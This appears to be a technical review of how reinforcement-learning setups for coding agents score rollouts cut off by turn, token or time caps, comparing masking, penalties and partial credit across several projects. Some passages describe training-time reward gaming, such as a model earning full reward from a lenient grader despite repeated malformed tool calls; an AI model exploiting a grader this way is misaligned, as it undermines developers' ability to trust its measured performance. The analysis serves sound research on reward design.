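They took the idea from earlier work, including *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which gives an existing model a budget notice without further training. The notice first explains how to use the tools at different budget levels, then lists each tool's used and remaining budget after every round. Listing the tools separately makes sense if some cost far more than others.

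The notice in *SWE-Master* counts only turns, although its training rollouts were also limited to 108,000 tokens and 5,400 seconds. A rollout that uses all 150 turns can therefore average no more than 720 tokens per turn. A model that opens several large files could run out of context while the notice still shows 60 turns remaining.

A language model may not always need a notice. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes, and a model can in principle count the turns in its context. Training with a fixed cap could therefore teach it that rollouts end at turn 150. This fails if the harness deletes old turns or the cap differs from the one used in training. It also fails for time limits, because the context may contain few clues about how much time has passed.

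There is little direct evidence on how much notices help in training. The main experiments in *SWE-Master* don't separate the effect of the notice from that of the other changes. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks with confirmed solutions. The trained agent most often used 120 to 140 of its 150 turns, while the version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. Knowing the limit might well lead a model to use most of its turns, but Song and colleagues also gave partial credit for unfinished work, which could have had the same effect.

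The clearest ablation comes from Pardo and colleagues, who trained agents with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. Seeing the time improved results on several tasks. The benefit was larger when rewards weren't discounted, where agents that couldn't see the time often became unstable. StepFun doesn't discount rewards either. However, much of the instability came from the critic, which had to learn a single value for states that looked the same but had different amounts of time left. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids that source of instability. The jumping problem remains without a critic, because the agent still can't learn to jump on the last step unless it has some way to tell which step that is.

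### What each treatment optimises

We can calculate how strongly each treatment pushes a model to finish. The derivation is ours, but part of it appears in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). For single-answer maths problems, that report writes the expected reward as the probability that a response fits within the limit times the accuracy of the responses that fit.

For one task, let $f$ be the finishing rate, $s$ the success rate among finished rollouts, and $u$ the share of cut-off rollouts whose work would pass if graded. There are four possible outcomes:

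- finished and correct, with probability $fs$
- finished and wrong, with probability $f(1-s)$
- cut off with correct work, with probability $(1-f)u$
- cut off with wrong work, with probability $(1-f)(1-u)$

The derivation assumes that groups are large enough for the group average to match the expected reward. It also assumes no clipping, no division by the standard deviation and no normalisation by length. If every rollout with outcome $o$ has the advantage $A_o$, and the outcome has probability $p_o$, the expected update is

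$$\sum_o A_o \nabla p_o$$

This uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, on which, as Shen and colleagues show, policy gradients rest. Inserting the four probabilities and collecting the terms gives

$$c\,\nabla f + f\,\nabla s + a(1-f)\,\nabla u$$

A correct submission always earns 1 more than a wrong one, so the middle term is the same in every treatment, and every treatment pushes $s$ up. The last term appears only if the system grades unfinished work at a fraction $a$ of the full reward. The treatments differ in the coefficient $c$, which is the average advantage of a finished rollout minus that of a cut-off one.

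If the system masks cut-off rollouts and leaves them out of the baseline, the baseline is $s$. Finished rollouts then have an average advantage of $s - s = 0$, and cut-off rollouts have zero advantage by definition, so $c = 0$. If the system masks cut-off rollouts but counts them as zeros in the baseline, the baseline falls to $fs$. Finished rollouts then have an average advantage of $s - fs$, so $c = s(1-f)$.

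Without masking, the system subtracts the same baseline from both kinds of rollout, so the baseline cancels and the coefficient $c$ is the difference in average reward. Then $c = s$ if cut-off rollouts score zero, $c = s + k$ if they score $-k$, and $c = s - au$ if the system grades them at the fraction $a$.

In this example, $f = 0.8$ and $u = 0.24$ are close to the rates Song and colleagues report, and $a = 0.5$ is the fraction they use. The values $s = 0.40$ and $k = 0.5$ are only illustrative.

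| Treatment of cut-off rollouts | Advantage: finished and correct | Advantage: finished and wrong | Advantage: cut off | Coefficient $c$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, left out of the baseline | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | $0$ | 0 |
| Masked, counted as zero in the baseline | +0.68 | −0.32 | 0 | $s(1-f)$ | 0.08 |
| Scored zero | +0.68 | −0.32 | −0.32 | $s$ | 0.40 |
| Penalised by $k$ | +0.78 | −0.22 | −0.72 | $s+k$ | 0.90 |
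| Graded at a fraction $a$ | +0.66 | −0.34 | +0.16 if correct, −0.34 if wrong | $s-au$ | 0.28 |

For small changes, with $u$ fixed, the update favors a one-point rise in the percentage of rollouts that finish as long as accuracy among finished rollouts falls by less than $c/f$ percentage points. This ratio is 0.5 for scoring zero, 0.35 for half credit, and about 1.13 for the penalty. The penalty therefore creates a direct incentive for premature completion, since a model can gain by submitting sooner even if accuracy falls by a full point for every extra point of finishing.

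The penalty also affects tasks the model can't solve. When $s = 0$, scoring truncated rollouts as zero gives the model no incentive to finish, but the penalty still gives it an incentive of 0.5. In a group where every attempt fails, a broken patch earns a positive advantage just because the model submitted it.

Masking has the opposite problem. In both masked rows of the table, a wrong submission has a negative advantage and a cut-off rollout has zero, so training favors running out of budget over submitting a wrong answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 rollouts finish and 32 of them are correct. If 16 of the 48 wrong ones ran to the cap instead, accuracy among finished rollouts would rise from 40% to 50%, even though the number of correct rollouts would stay the same. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't keep the finishing rate steady, because the $f\,\nabla s$ term can still lower it.

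Grading unfinished work can also reward running out of budget, but only when $au > s$, which could happen on a task where the model tends to submit too early. For example, with $s = 0.1$, $u = 0.3$ and half credit, the coefficient is −0.05. Using a critic's estimate would give $c = s - v$, where $v$ is the average value the critic assigns to cut-off rollouts. If $v = s$, the push towards finishing disappears, as it does when the system masks these rollouts and leaves them out of the baseline.

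Real training departs from the assumptions. Song and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation or by each rollout's length, but they use clipping, and their groups contain only four rollouts. If masking removes three of them, there is nothing to compare the last one with. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales all the terms for a task by the same factor, so it changes which tasks count most but not the exchange rate. Dividing by length reduces the influence of cut-off rollouts where they are the longest.

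The Skywork results fit the calculation fairly well. With cut-off responses scored as zero, about 40% of responses hit the limit at first. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses were cut off, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. In a separate comparison of zero scoring with the two kinds of masking, the truncation rates were in the order that the coefficients 0, $s(1-f)$ and $s$ predict.

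## Leaving cut-off rollouts out of the training loss

Masking cut-off rollouts began in training on maths problems, where the model writes one long answer and uses no tools. Developers of coding agents then adopted the method and extended it to other limits. Masking removes unfair penalties on sound work along with fair penalties on bad work, so its effect depends on what the cut-off rollouts contain.

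### Overlong filtering in single-turn maths

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. Each rollout is a single response, which earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. By default, a response that hits the token cap gets a punitive reward. If that reward is −1, the default is equivalent to scoring cut-off rollouts as zero, because GRPO's normalisation produces the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from 1 and 0.

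Yu and colleagues object that counting truncated responses as failures adds noise to the reward. Their final system stops every response at 20,480 tokens, so a sound argument that needs 21,000 tokens would fail, while a shorter version of it would earn full reward. Training then discourages reasoning steps in one response that it encourages in another, which can give the model inconsistent feedback about whether they are valid. Overlong filtering avoids this by giving every token in a truncated response zero weight in the loss.

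On AIME 2024, a maths competition, filtering raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable. The other changes followed one at a time:

| Change added | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for long responses | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Replacing groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

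Each figure averages 32 attempts at the exam, which reduces random variation from taking the test but not from training the model. Filtering was also added first, so its six points don't show how much it would add to a system that already had the other changes, which may not be much. According to nano-verl's *Recipe*, which documents the DAPO training code, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering. The recipe explains that it leaves filtering out because it overlaps with the gradual length penalty.

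Yu and colleagues also report that very long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words. They give every token equal weight partly because ordinary GRPO, which averages the loss within each response, penalises these patterns too weakly. But filtering removes the penalty for responses that reach the cap.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested filtering by training 8-billion-parameter models on maths with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000, where the responses it removed were more often repetitive or failed to end. This may be because a higher cap lets most sound responses finish and leaves mainly broken ones to filter.

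### DeepSWE's compact filtering

An agent can also run out of turns or time, so Together AI extended the method when training DeepSWE. Its compact filtering masks any rollout that reaches the context cap, the turn cap or the 20-minute timeout. Yu and colleagues worried about penalising good work, but Together AI's argument is mostly about rewarding bad work:

1. An agent can stumble on a patch that passes the tests without realising it.
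2. If the system tests its unfinished work at the cap, the rollout earns the full reward.
3. That reward reinforces everything the agent did, including any aimless edits after the fix.
4. These habits build up over training until the reward collapses.
5. Only deliberate submission should therefore earn a reward, which also encourages the agent to test its work before submitting.

For example, suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two submit working patches and five submit broken ones. The eighth fixes the bug in 10 turns, then edits unrelated files until it reaches a 100-turn cap. If its patch passes, its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 2/7 = +0.71, and training encourages the 90 aimless turns as well as the 10 useful ones. If the system instead scores it as zero, its advantage is −2/7 = −0.29, and training discourages the useful turns too. Masking the rollout avoids both problems by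 leaving all 100 turns out of the loss.

The first premise is plausible, since about a quarter of the cut-off rollouts that Song and colleagues tested contained a correct fix. But they attribute this to repeated checking, which is different from a lucky patch followed by random edits. Both can produce working code, so passing the tests doesn't show which one happened.

The third premise also applies to rollouts that end with a successful submission, since training reinforces the aimless turns in those too. An agent can also submit a lucky patch without understanding it, so requiring submission removes only some of the undeserved rewards.

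The conclusion also doesn't favor masking over scoring every cut-off rollout as zero, which would equally ensure that only submitted work earns a reward. To justify preferring masking, Together AI needs something like the argument in *DAPO* that a cut-off rollout may contain good work that training shouldn't discourage.

### What DeepSWE's experiments can't separate

Together AI trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with and without compact filtering, and concluded that filtering "prevents or delays" reward collapse. Preventing collapse would be a much stronger result than delaying it, but distinguishing the two requires a long enough training run.

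How the run without filtering scored cut-off rollouts also matters. DeepSWE was built with rLLM, an open-source framework for training agents. In the code on rLLM's *Agent Execution Engine* page, when the filter is off and the environment has a final reward function, the engine calls that function on cut-off rollouts even if the agent never submitted, instead of automatically scoring them zero. This is forced submission with full credit, the situation Together AI describes in its argument.

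If the ablation used this code, it compared masking with forced submission, so it can't show that masking is better than scoring zero. Either masking or scoring zero might have prevented the collapse by removing rewards for unsubmitted work. The ablation also applied the filter to all three caps at once, so most of the benefit could have come from one of them, for example from masking rollouts that timed out because the servers were slow.

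Together AI's other finding is that the average response became shorter during training while the number of steps rose, so the agent thought much less in each step. Together AI credits compact filtering with reducing excessive thinking and spreading the reasoning across more steps. But these measurements come from a single run with filtering enabled, and there are several other possible explanations:

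- The context cap favours short steps. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* labels its training script as using a 16K context. At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent would fill that in about eight steps, so mainly agents with shorter steps could do a long investigation and still submit. Scoring cut-off rollouts as zero would favour short steps too.
- DeepSWE also changed how the loss accounts for length. Together AI divides the loss by the maximum context length to remove a bias in GRPO that makes incorrect responses longer. This could have shortened responses without any filtering.
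- The number of steps can rise without masking. Golubev and colleagues penalised long rollouts, and their agent also took more steps and submitted more often in the second stage of training. They had doubled the turn cap for that stage, which probably explains some of the increase.
- The lengths may include tool results. rLLM counts tool output as part of the response, so if Together AI used this count, shorter logs or file listings could account for part of the drop.

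A second run with the same settings but no filter would have ruled out some of these explanations. A third, with cut-off rollouts scored as zero, would have shown whether masking itself made a difference.

### Whether a masked rollout still counts in the baseline

Reports often describe masking without explaining whether the cut-off rollout also leaves the group baseline or stays in it, usually with a reward of zero. The choice changes the advantages of the other rollouts, as these groups of eight show under leave-one-out:

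| Group | Cut-off rollouts dropped from the baseline | Cut-off rollouts kept in the baseline as zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 3 wrong, 3 cut off | Correct +0.75, wrong −0.50 | Correct +0.86, wrong −0.29 |
| 3 correct, 5 cut off | Correct 0 | Correct +0.71 |
| 3 wrong, 5 cut off | Wrong 0 | Wrong 0 |

The middle row shows the largest difference. If the system drops the five cut-off rollouts, the remaining three all have the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. If it keeps them as zeros, each of the three successes is compared with a baseline of 2/7, so training makes finishing correctly more likely, even though it never directly discourages running out of budget. The previous section calculated this small push towards finishing for large groups.

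Neither approach helps when every finished rollout is wrong. The model learns nothing from the group, however many attempts ran to the cap.

Keeping the zeros also gives the remaining advantages a positive total whenever some rollout in the group succeeded. Leave-one-out advantages add up to zero across a full group, and the cut-off rollouts' advantages are negative in this case, so masking them leaves a positive sum. In the first group, the five finished rollouts' advantages add up to 6/7, or about +0.86, so training encourages finished rollouts more than it discourages them.

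In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze writes that DAPO calculates advantages before masking, which would keep cut-off rollouts in the baseline. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' description, in which they mask only the loss of truncated samples, but they don't specify the baseline. The public recipe omits filtering, so it can't be used to check. Kalomaze considers calculating advantages before masking biased in two ways, because a long rollout lowers the baseline by counting as a failure and is then left out of the update.

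### What the rLLM code does

The rLLM code suggests that DeepSWE kept masked rollouts in the baseline. When the filter is on and a rollout reaches the token, turn or time limit, the engine sets the mask for every response token to zero and skips the final tests. It still returns the rollout with the others, including its reward, which is zero if the environment gave none during the rollout.

The trainer calculates the baseline in a separate step, and rollouts with an all-zero mask count as failures there unless the trainer removes them. The baseline therefore probably included them, but the engine code doesn't prove it. The engine may also have changed since Together AI trained DeepSWE.

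The same code doesn't fully match Together AI's description of compact filtering, which includes masking timeouts that come from tool execution. If a tool call is still running when the time limit arrives, the engine records the stop reason as an environment timeout, which isn't one of the three reasons that trigger the mask. The rollout then goes on to the final tests and can earn a reward without a submission. For example, an agent could be rewarded if it fixes the bug and then starts a build that is still running at the time limit.

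The engine can also mask a rollout in which the agent submitted. It checks the token and time limits before checking whether the agent has finished, so a rollout that reaches the token cap on the turn when the agent submits counts as truncated. This probably affects few rollouts, but the recorded stop reason may not match what the agent did.

### Masking in 2026

NVIDIA used overlong filtering in both software stages of Nemotron 3 Super's training. The single-step stage is much like the maths setting in *DAPO*, but the stage with full bug-fixing rollouts also limits turns and time.

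NVIDIA doesn't say whether the filter also covers those caps. If it covers only the token limit, it would mask just one of the three imagined attempts at the DeepChem bug, the one where the agent filled its context with test logs. The attempts that ran out of turns or time would still count in training.

NVIDIA uses 32 rollouts per task in the full-rollout stage, so masking does less harm than in the groups of four that Song and colleagues used. If a fifth of the 32 hit the cap, about 26 would remain for comparison.

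rLLM's current configuration also includes compact filtering, with separate switches for timeouts and errors. A developer can therefore mask infrastructure failures but still score timeouts, as *OpenThoughts-Agent* does.

### Nebius's objection

Golubev and colleagues, mostly at Nebius AI, warn against masking by length. They accept that it is meant to reduce reward noise and mention DeepSWE as an example. Their training also builds on DAPO, but they adapted its length penalty and not its filter.

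Their general objection is that a hand-written filter changes what the model learns from. The training algorithm assumes that its data have the same distribution as the model's own behaviour. If a model loops until the cap in 30% of its attempts and the system drops all of them, training uses only the 70% that finished. Training can then raise the success rate among finished attempts without making the model finish more often.

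Their more specific objection is about repetitive loops, which often caused their overlong rollouts. Discarding these rollouts also removes the negative examples of looping. The agent then gets no penalty for repeating itself and doesn't learn to break out of loops, so looping can become more frequent as training continues.

Golubev and colleagues write that masking can lead to more looping. Their reasoning is sound, but this is an observation rather than a measured effect. They don't compare a masked run with an unmasked one, and they don't report in their main text how many overlong rollouts contained loops, so their results don't show how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

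Golubev and colleagues do use masking before reinforcement learning, when they train the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful rollouts. They mask the turns that caused formatting errors. This is consistent with their objection, because imitation makes every unmasked token more likely, and masking a bad turn prevents the model from learning to copy it. In reinforcement learning, a bad rollout can have a negative advantage, and masking it removes that penalty.

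Kalomaze similarly points out that no filter removes overlong attempts in deployment. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so excluding long rollouts could remove much of the training signal on those problems. Kalomaze suspects that this contributed to rising training rewards and falling evaluation scores in Open-R1, a Hugging Face project. But the project's developers reported that larger batches mostly fixed the problem, and kalomaze acknowledges that too many other factors were involved to show that masking was responsible.

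### How a defender of masking could reply

DeepSWE and the Nebius agent may have different kinds of cut-off rollouts. Together AI trained DeepSWE by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Golubev and colleagues built the Nebius agent from the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved only about 11% of SWE-bench Verified and often wrote badly formatted commands. Supervised training raised the solve rate to about 20%. The Nebius agent may have got stuck repeating commands more often, while DeepSWE may have more often used up its context on long but useful reasoning.

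The two projects also trained on different tasks. Together AI chose 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym because the agent could learn gradually from easier problems to harder ones. In two other collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, every attempt failed on many of the tasks, and the model improved little. Golubev and colleagues used 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench and made the set harder for their second stage by removing those the model often solved. An agent may be more likely to repeat the same actions when a task is beyond its abilities, so the same cap could cut off mostly sound work in one project and mostly loops in the other.

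Another reply is that leaving loops in the loss doesn't guarantee a penalty, because a looping rollout has no effect on training if every rollout in its group scores zero. After supervised training, the Nebius model solved 43% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in ten attempts, so on the other 57% a group of ten would contain no success. The share may differ on training tasks, but the same problem applies. Golubev and colleagues avoid it with their length penalty, which gives a long loop a lower reward than a short failure. Their objection is therefore a stronger argument for a length penalty than for scoring long rollouts as zero.

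Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the predicted increase in looping. When they trained an instruction-tuned model without filtering, a growing share of its overlong responses were repetitive and failed to stop. That share fell significantly with filtering. They suggest that filtering helped the model distinguish finished responses from truncated ones and so learn better when to stop.

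Liu and colleagues measured repetition as a share of overlong responses, not of all responses, so the share can fall even if repetition becomes more common. If 100 of 1,000 responses are overlong and 60 of those are repetitive, the share is 60%. If filtering raises those numbers to 200 and 80, the share falls to 40%. This could matter because the models trained with filtering at a cap of 20,000 tokens also wrote longer responses. The finding also may not carry over to agents, because repeating a sentence in a maths answer is a different failure from running a command that keeps returning the same error.

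Masking can also be combined with a penalty. In the best case Kalomaze describes, the penalty begins before the cap and trains the model to finish earlier, until the filter rarely removes anything. This can fail if the penalty is too weak or if some tasks keep producing long rollouts anyway. Kalomaze adds that many public implementations include the filter but leave out the penalty.

The final scores don't settle the disagreement. During reinforcement learning, DeepSWE went from 23% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified with masking, while the Nebius agent went from 20.5% to 39.0% with a length penalty. The gains are nearly equal, so neither treatment seems essential for a coding agent to improve, although the models and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. But Song and colleagues saw training collapse when they masked cut-off rollouts.

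A developer with good logs can treat cut-off rollouts differently depending on why they were cut off. Before training, they could read a sample and count how many were looping, making progress or waiting for a server. Masking server failures is easy to justify because the agent didn't cause them. If most of the rollouts at the turn cap are loops, masking those would remove the examples that could teach the agent to stop looping.

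## Scoring cut-off rollouts with zero, a penalty or partial credit

Developers who keep cut-off rollouts in the loss have to decide what reward to give them. Published choices range from a reward lower than that for an ordinary failure to 80% of the reward for a success. The right choice depends largely on what the model was doing when the cap stopped it.

### Penalties that grow with length

*Kimi K2* truncates and penalises any response that exceeds the token budget for its type of task. Because the system stops the response at the budget, it can't distinguish an answer that needed ten more tokens from one that would never have ended, so the penalty discourages both.

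Golubev and colleagues start their penalty before the cap and let it grow. If a rollout takes $n$ turns, the threshold is $n_0$ and the turn cap is $N$, the penalty is

$$P(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le n_0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{n - n_0}{N - n_0} & \text{if } n_0 < n \le N \end{cases}$$

The reward is the test result, 1 or 0, minus $P(n)$. With an illustrative threshold of 40 turns and a cap of 80, the rewards are:

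| Turns used | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 80 | 0 | −1 |

A working patch submitted on turn 80 therefore gets the same reward as a broken one submitted on turn 5. In a group with one such success and nine quick failures, all ten rewards are zero, and the model learns nothing from the only attempt that solved the task. If the failures had taken 60 turns each, they would have scored −0.5, and the success would still have scored higher at 0. The penalty is therefore most harmful on tasks where failed attempts are much shorter than successful ones.

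Under this formula, each turn past the threshold lowers the score by 1/40 of a point, so another turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose an agent on turn 50 has a patch with a 60% chance of passing and could spend eight more turns running the full test suite and fixing what it finds. Those turns would lower its score by 0.2, so the agent should submit immediately unless they would raise that chance above 80%. On a task it can't solve, its best policy is to give up before turn 40.

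Both effects encourage the agent to finish too early. Turns rose after Golubev and colleagues doubled the cap, but this doesn't contradict the point, because the larger cap may also have loosened the penalty. If the threshold doubled too, the reward for a success on turn 80 in the example would rise from 0 to 1.

### Zero for tasks that should be short

*Maco-RL* trains 27-billion-parameter models on four kinds of task at once. It scores cut-off rollouts as zero only on office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. The paper's reason is that these tasks rarely need long interaction, so an overrun may well come from repeated tool calls or invalid output. For the other three kinds, it tests whatever work exists at the cap and multiplies the score by 0.8.

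The lengths of the rollouts mostly support this distinction. These are averages from the training of Qwen3.8-27B:

| Kind of task | Average turns, training steps 1–20 | Average turns, training steps 180–200 | Turn cap | Reward if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 6.7 | 8.4 | 50 | 0 |
| Terminal operations | 14.9 | 16.1 | 150 | 0.8 × test result |
| Bug fixing | 46.6 | 62.3 | 150 | 0.8 × test result |
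| Feature development | 77.4 | 110.7 | 150 | 0.8 × test result |

An office rollout that reaches turn 50 has taken about six times as many turns as usual, so it is probably stuck. But by the end of training, the average feature-development rollout used almost three quarters of its allowed turns, so some sound attempts probably ran out of turns. Terminal tasks average 16 turns against a cap of 150, but they include installing software and processing data, and a few slow commands could use up the hour allowed for each rollout.

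Giving cut-off rollouts zero also removes more reward on office tasks than on bug fixing, because the office grader gives partial scores. A finished rollout with a task score of at least 0.7 gets a reward of 1, and one with a lower score gets that score as its reward. A rollout that has done 60% of the work when it hits the cap therefore gets 0 instead of 0.6.

Giving cut-off rollouts a score of zero doesn't penalise bad behaviour in rollouts that end before the cap. In the first training stage of *Maco-RL*, the reward on office tasks collapsed repeatedly because the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format. The harness rejected the calls, but the language model that graded the results often gave high scores anyway. One rollout at step 93 earned the full reward although the harness had rejected calls 90 times in 144 turns. It ended within the 150-turn limit, so a rule for cut-off rollouts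 would not have affected it. Two steps later, every office rollout in the training data contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of all turns.

The developers made the grader check what the tools had really done, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a stricter rule after each collapse:

| Reward failed at | Training restarted from | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each format error |
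| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the response budget to 64K tokens; cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call |

The 50-turn budget would have stopped the 144-turn rollout, but training collapsed again 57 steps after the restart that introduced it, presumably because a model can write many malformed calls in 50 turns. After the last change, training stayed stable for 100 steps, until step 270, which was longer than either of the previous two attempts. Each restart kept the earlier rules, so it isn't clear whether the last change would have been enough alone. But that change acted directly on malformed calls, while the turn budget punished only rollouts in which they continued long enough to reach the limit.

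### Half credit for a fix that was never submitted

Song and colleagues found that about a quarter of their cut-off rollouts already contained a working fix. They first trained their 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful rollouts of at most 100 turns and 80,000 tokens, then allowed longer rollouts during reinforcement learning. In the early stages of reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes kept writing and modifying unit tests without ever submitting. These rollouts scored zero, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

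In the plotted training run, the average reward starts at 0.35. If caps cut off a fifth of rollouts at that point, as they did early in training, scoring those rollouts zero would have marked about one in eight working patches as failures.

Their solution is forced submission. When a rollout runs out of time, turns or tokens, the harness takes the current state of the repository as the agent's patch and runs the tests. If $r$ is the test result, the reward is

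$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submitted} \\ 0.5\,r & \text{if the rollout hit a cap} \end{cases}$$

With half credit, the agent still gains by submitting, but a correct fix in a cut-off rollout is no longer scored as a failure. About three quarters of the cut-off rollouts contained no working fix. These still score zero and count in training, so training keeps the negative examples of endless checking that masking would have removed.

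Training with this reward was stable, and the average reward and number of turns both rose. The same recipe raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.6% to 33.4%, a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 3.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

#### The comparison with masking

Song and colleagues also trained their model with DeepSWE's method, which masks cut-off rollouts and sets their reward to zero. The reward declined steadily until training collapsed. This is the most direct evidence that masking can harm a coding agent, because both runs started from the same model.

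They give two reasons for the difference from DeepSWE. Together AI applied reinforcement learning to a model without first training it on coding rollouts, whereas their model had already learned from many long ones. DeepSWE also trained on R2E-Gym, which they consider simpler than their mixture of tasks.

Their data give the second explanation some support. Before training, they had two stronger models attempt tasks from four collections. The models solved 71% of R2E-Gym tasks at least once, compared with 65% for SWE-rebench, 45% for SWE-smith and 44% for SWE-Gym. SWE-rebench supplied more than half of the rollouts chosen for imitation, and its gap with R2E-Gym is fairly small. But the models solved R2E-Gym tasks more reliably, with 5.7 successful rollouts per solved task against 2.5 for SWE-rebench. This comparison is rough because the number of attempts per task varied from 3 to 12.

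Neither explanation describes how masking caused the collapse. One possibility is that the imitation stage had given the model a habit of checking at length, and masking removed any direct pressure against it. Another is that masking left too few rollouts to compare in each group of four. If 20% of rollouts were cut off, independently of one another, about 59% of groups would lose at least one rollout to masking, and 18% would lose two or more. DeepSWE uses groups of eight, which leave more rollouts to compare.

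Compared with masking, the half-credit run also made two changes at once, rewarding working patches at the cap and penalising broken ones. A run that scored all cut-off rollouts as zero would show whether the penalty alone was enough. Song and colleagues say that training with zero rewards collapsed, which suggests it wasn't, but they plot only the masked and half-credit runs. They also tested only one credit value, so half may not be the best fraction.

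### Half credit with a length penalty on successes

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, use the same fraction for a much smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters. A rollout that solves its task but hits a cap on context, tokens per turn, turns or time scores 0.5, and every failure scores 0, however long it took. They use no overlong masking or linear penalty. Training with reinforcement learning alone, on about 1,500 synthetic software tasks, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.4% to 61.5%.

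They control length with a penalty that applies only to rollouts that finish and succeed. If such a rollout contains $n$ tokens written by the model, and $N$ tokens are free, it earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $N = 10{,}000$, a success of 20,000 tokens earns 0.86, one of 40,000 earns 0.72 and one of 80,000 earns 0.58. Each doubling costs the same 0.14, so an extra thousand tokens matters less the longer the rollout already is. The penalty that Golubev and colleagues use charges the same amount for every turn past the threshold and takes away the whole reward at the cap.

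Because failures carry no penalty, the agent doesn't gain by giving up early on a hard task. Tool output doesn't count towards $n$, so the agent can run many tests and still keep $n$ low if it writes little.

The length penalty can make a finished success worth less than a cut-off one. A finished success earns less than 0.5, the reward for a cut-off success, once $n$ exceeds $N e^{0.5/\alpha}$. With the values above, that takes about 122,000 tokens, far more than the agent normally writes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would take only about 27,000, and beyond that point the agent would earn more by running into the cap than by submitting. A developer who combines these rewards therefore has to keep the length penalty weak enough that finishing still earns more.

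Kim and colleagues introduced the length penalty in the third of five training rounds. Between the second and third rounds, the model's average output on SWE-bench Verified fell from 16,300 to 13,200 tokens, while its average number of turns rose from 30.2 to 33.7 and its success rate from 53.4% to 58.3%. One would expect fewer tokens and more turns from a penalty that counts only the tokens the agent writes. In the fifth round, they doubled the caps to about 131,000 tokens of context and 150 turns, and the averages rose to 19,300 output tokens and 62.9 turns. The tasks also changed in every round, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause of these shifts.

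Some evidence suggests that this reward didn't teach the agent to run out of budget. In a second harness not used in training, the trained agent reached the turn cap in 9.8% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. But it also solved more tasks, which gave it more opportunities to stop, and there is no comparison run without the half credit.

How an agent has to submit its work can matter as much as the reward. Kim and colleagues first tried the R2E-Gym harness, which required a dedicated action to finish, and the untrained model reached the turn limit in about 96% of attempts. They then built a simpler harness with more familiar tools, which ends the rollout when the model sends a message without a tool call. The same model, still untrained, solved 37.2% of tasks in the new harness, up from 8.3% in R2E-Gym. A larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, solved 66.5% in both. When a small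 model fails to submit, the cause may therefore be trouble with the harness's instructions more than poor judgement about when to stop. This is less likely to explain the results of Song and colleagues, who also built on R2E-Gym, because their model had learned from many rollouts in that harness.

### Whether partial credit rewards accidents

Together AI's argument for masking was that an agent can stumble on a working patch and then wander until the cap, and that rewarding the rollout reinforces the wandering. Partial credit weakens this effect without removing it. Under leave-one-out, a cut-off rollout with a working patch has the advantage

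$$A = a - m$$

where $a$ is the credit it receives and $m$ is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. For groups of eight in which every other success was submitted:

| Credit for the cut-off success | 1 of the other 7 succeeds | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.86 | +0.57 | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | +0.66 | +0.37 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
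| None | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −0.86 |

If a rollout that found a working fix but was cut off gets half credit, training discourages it when more than half of the other rollouts succeed and encourages it when fewer do. This is reasonable for an agent that checks its work too much. On an easy task, the agent learns to submit in time, as the other rollouts did, and on a hard task it isn't punished for one of the few fixes that worked. With a credit of 0.8, training discourages the rollout only when more than 80% of the others succeed, so it encourages nearly all cut-off successes.

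This pattern is less helpful for accidental successes, because partial credit gives the most encouragement on hard tasks, where luck probably accounts for a larger share of successes. If the agent in Together AI's scenario fixes a hard bug by chance in 10 turns and then wanders for 90, half credit still reinforces those 90 turns, though less than half as strongly as full credit would.

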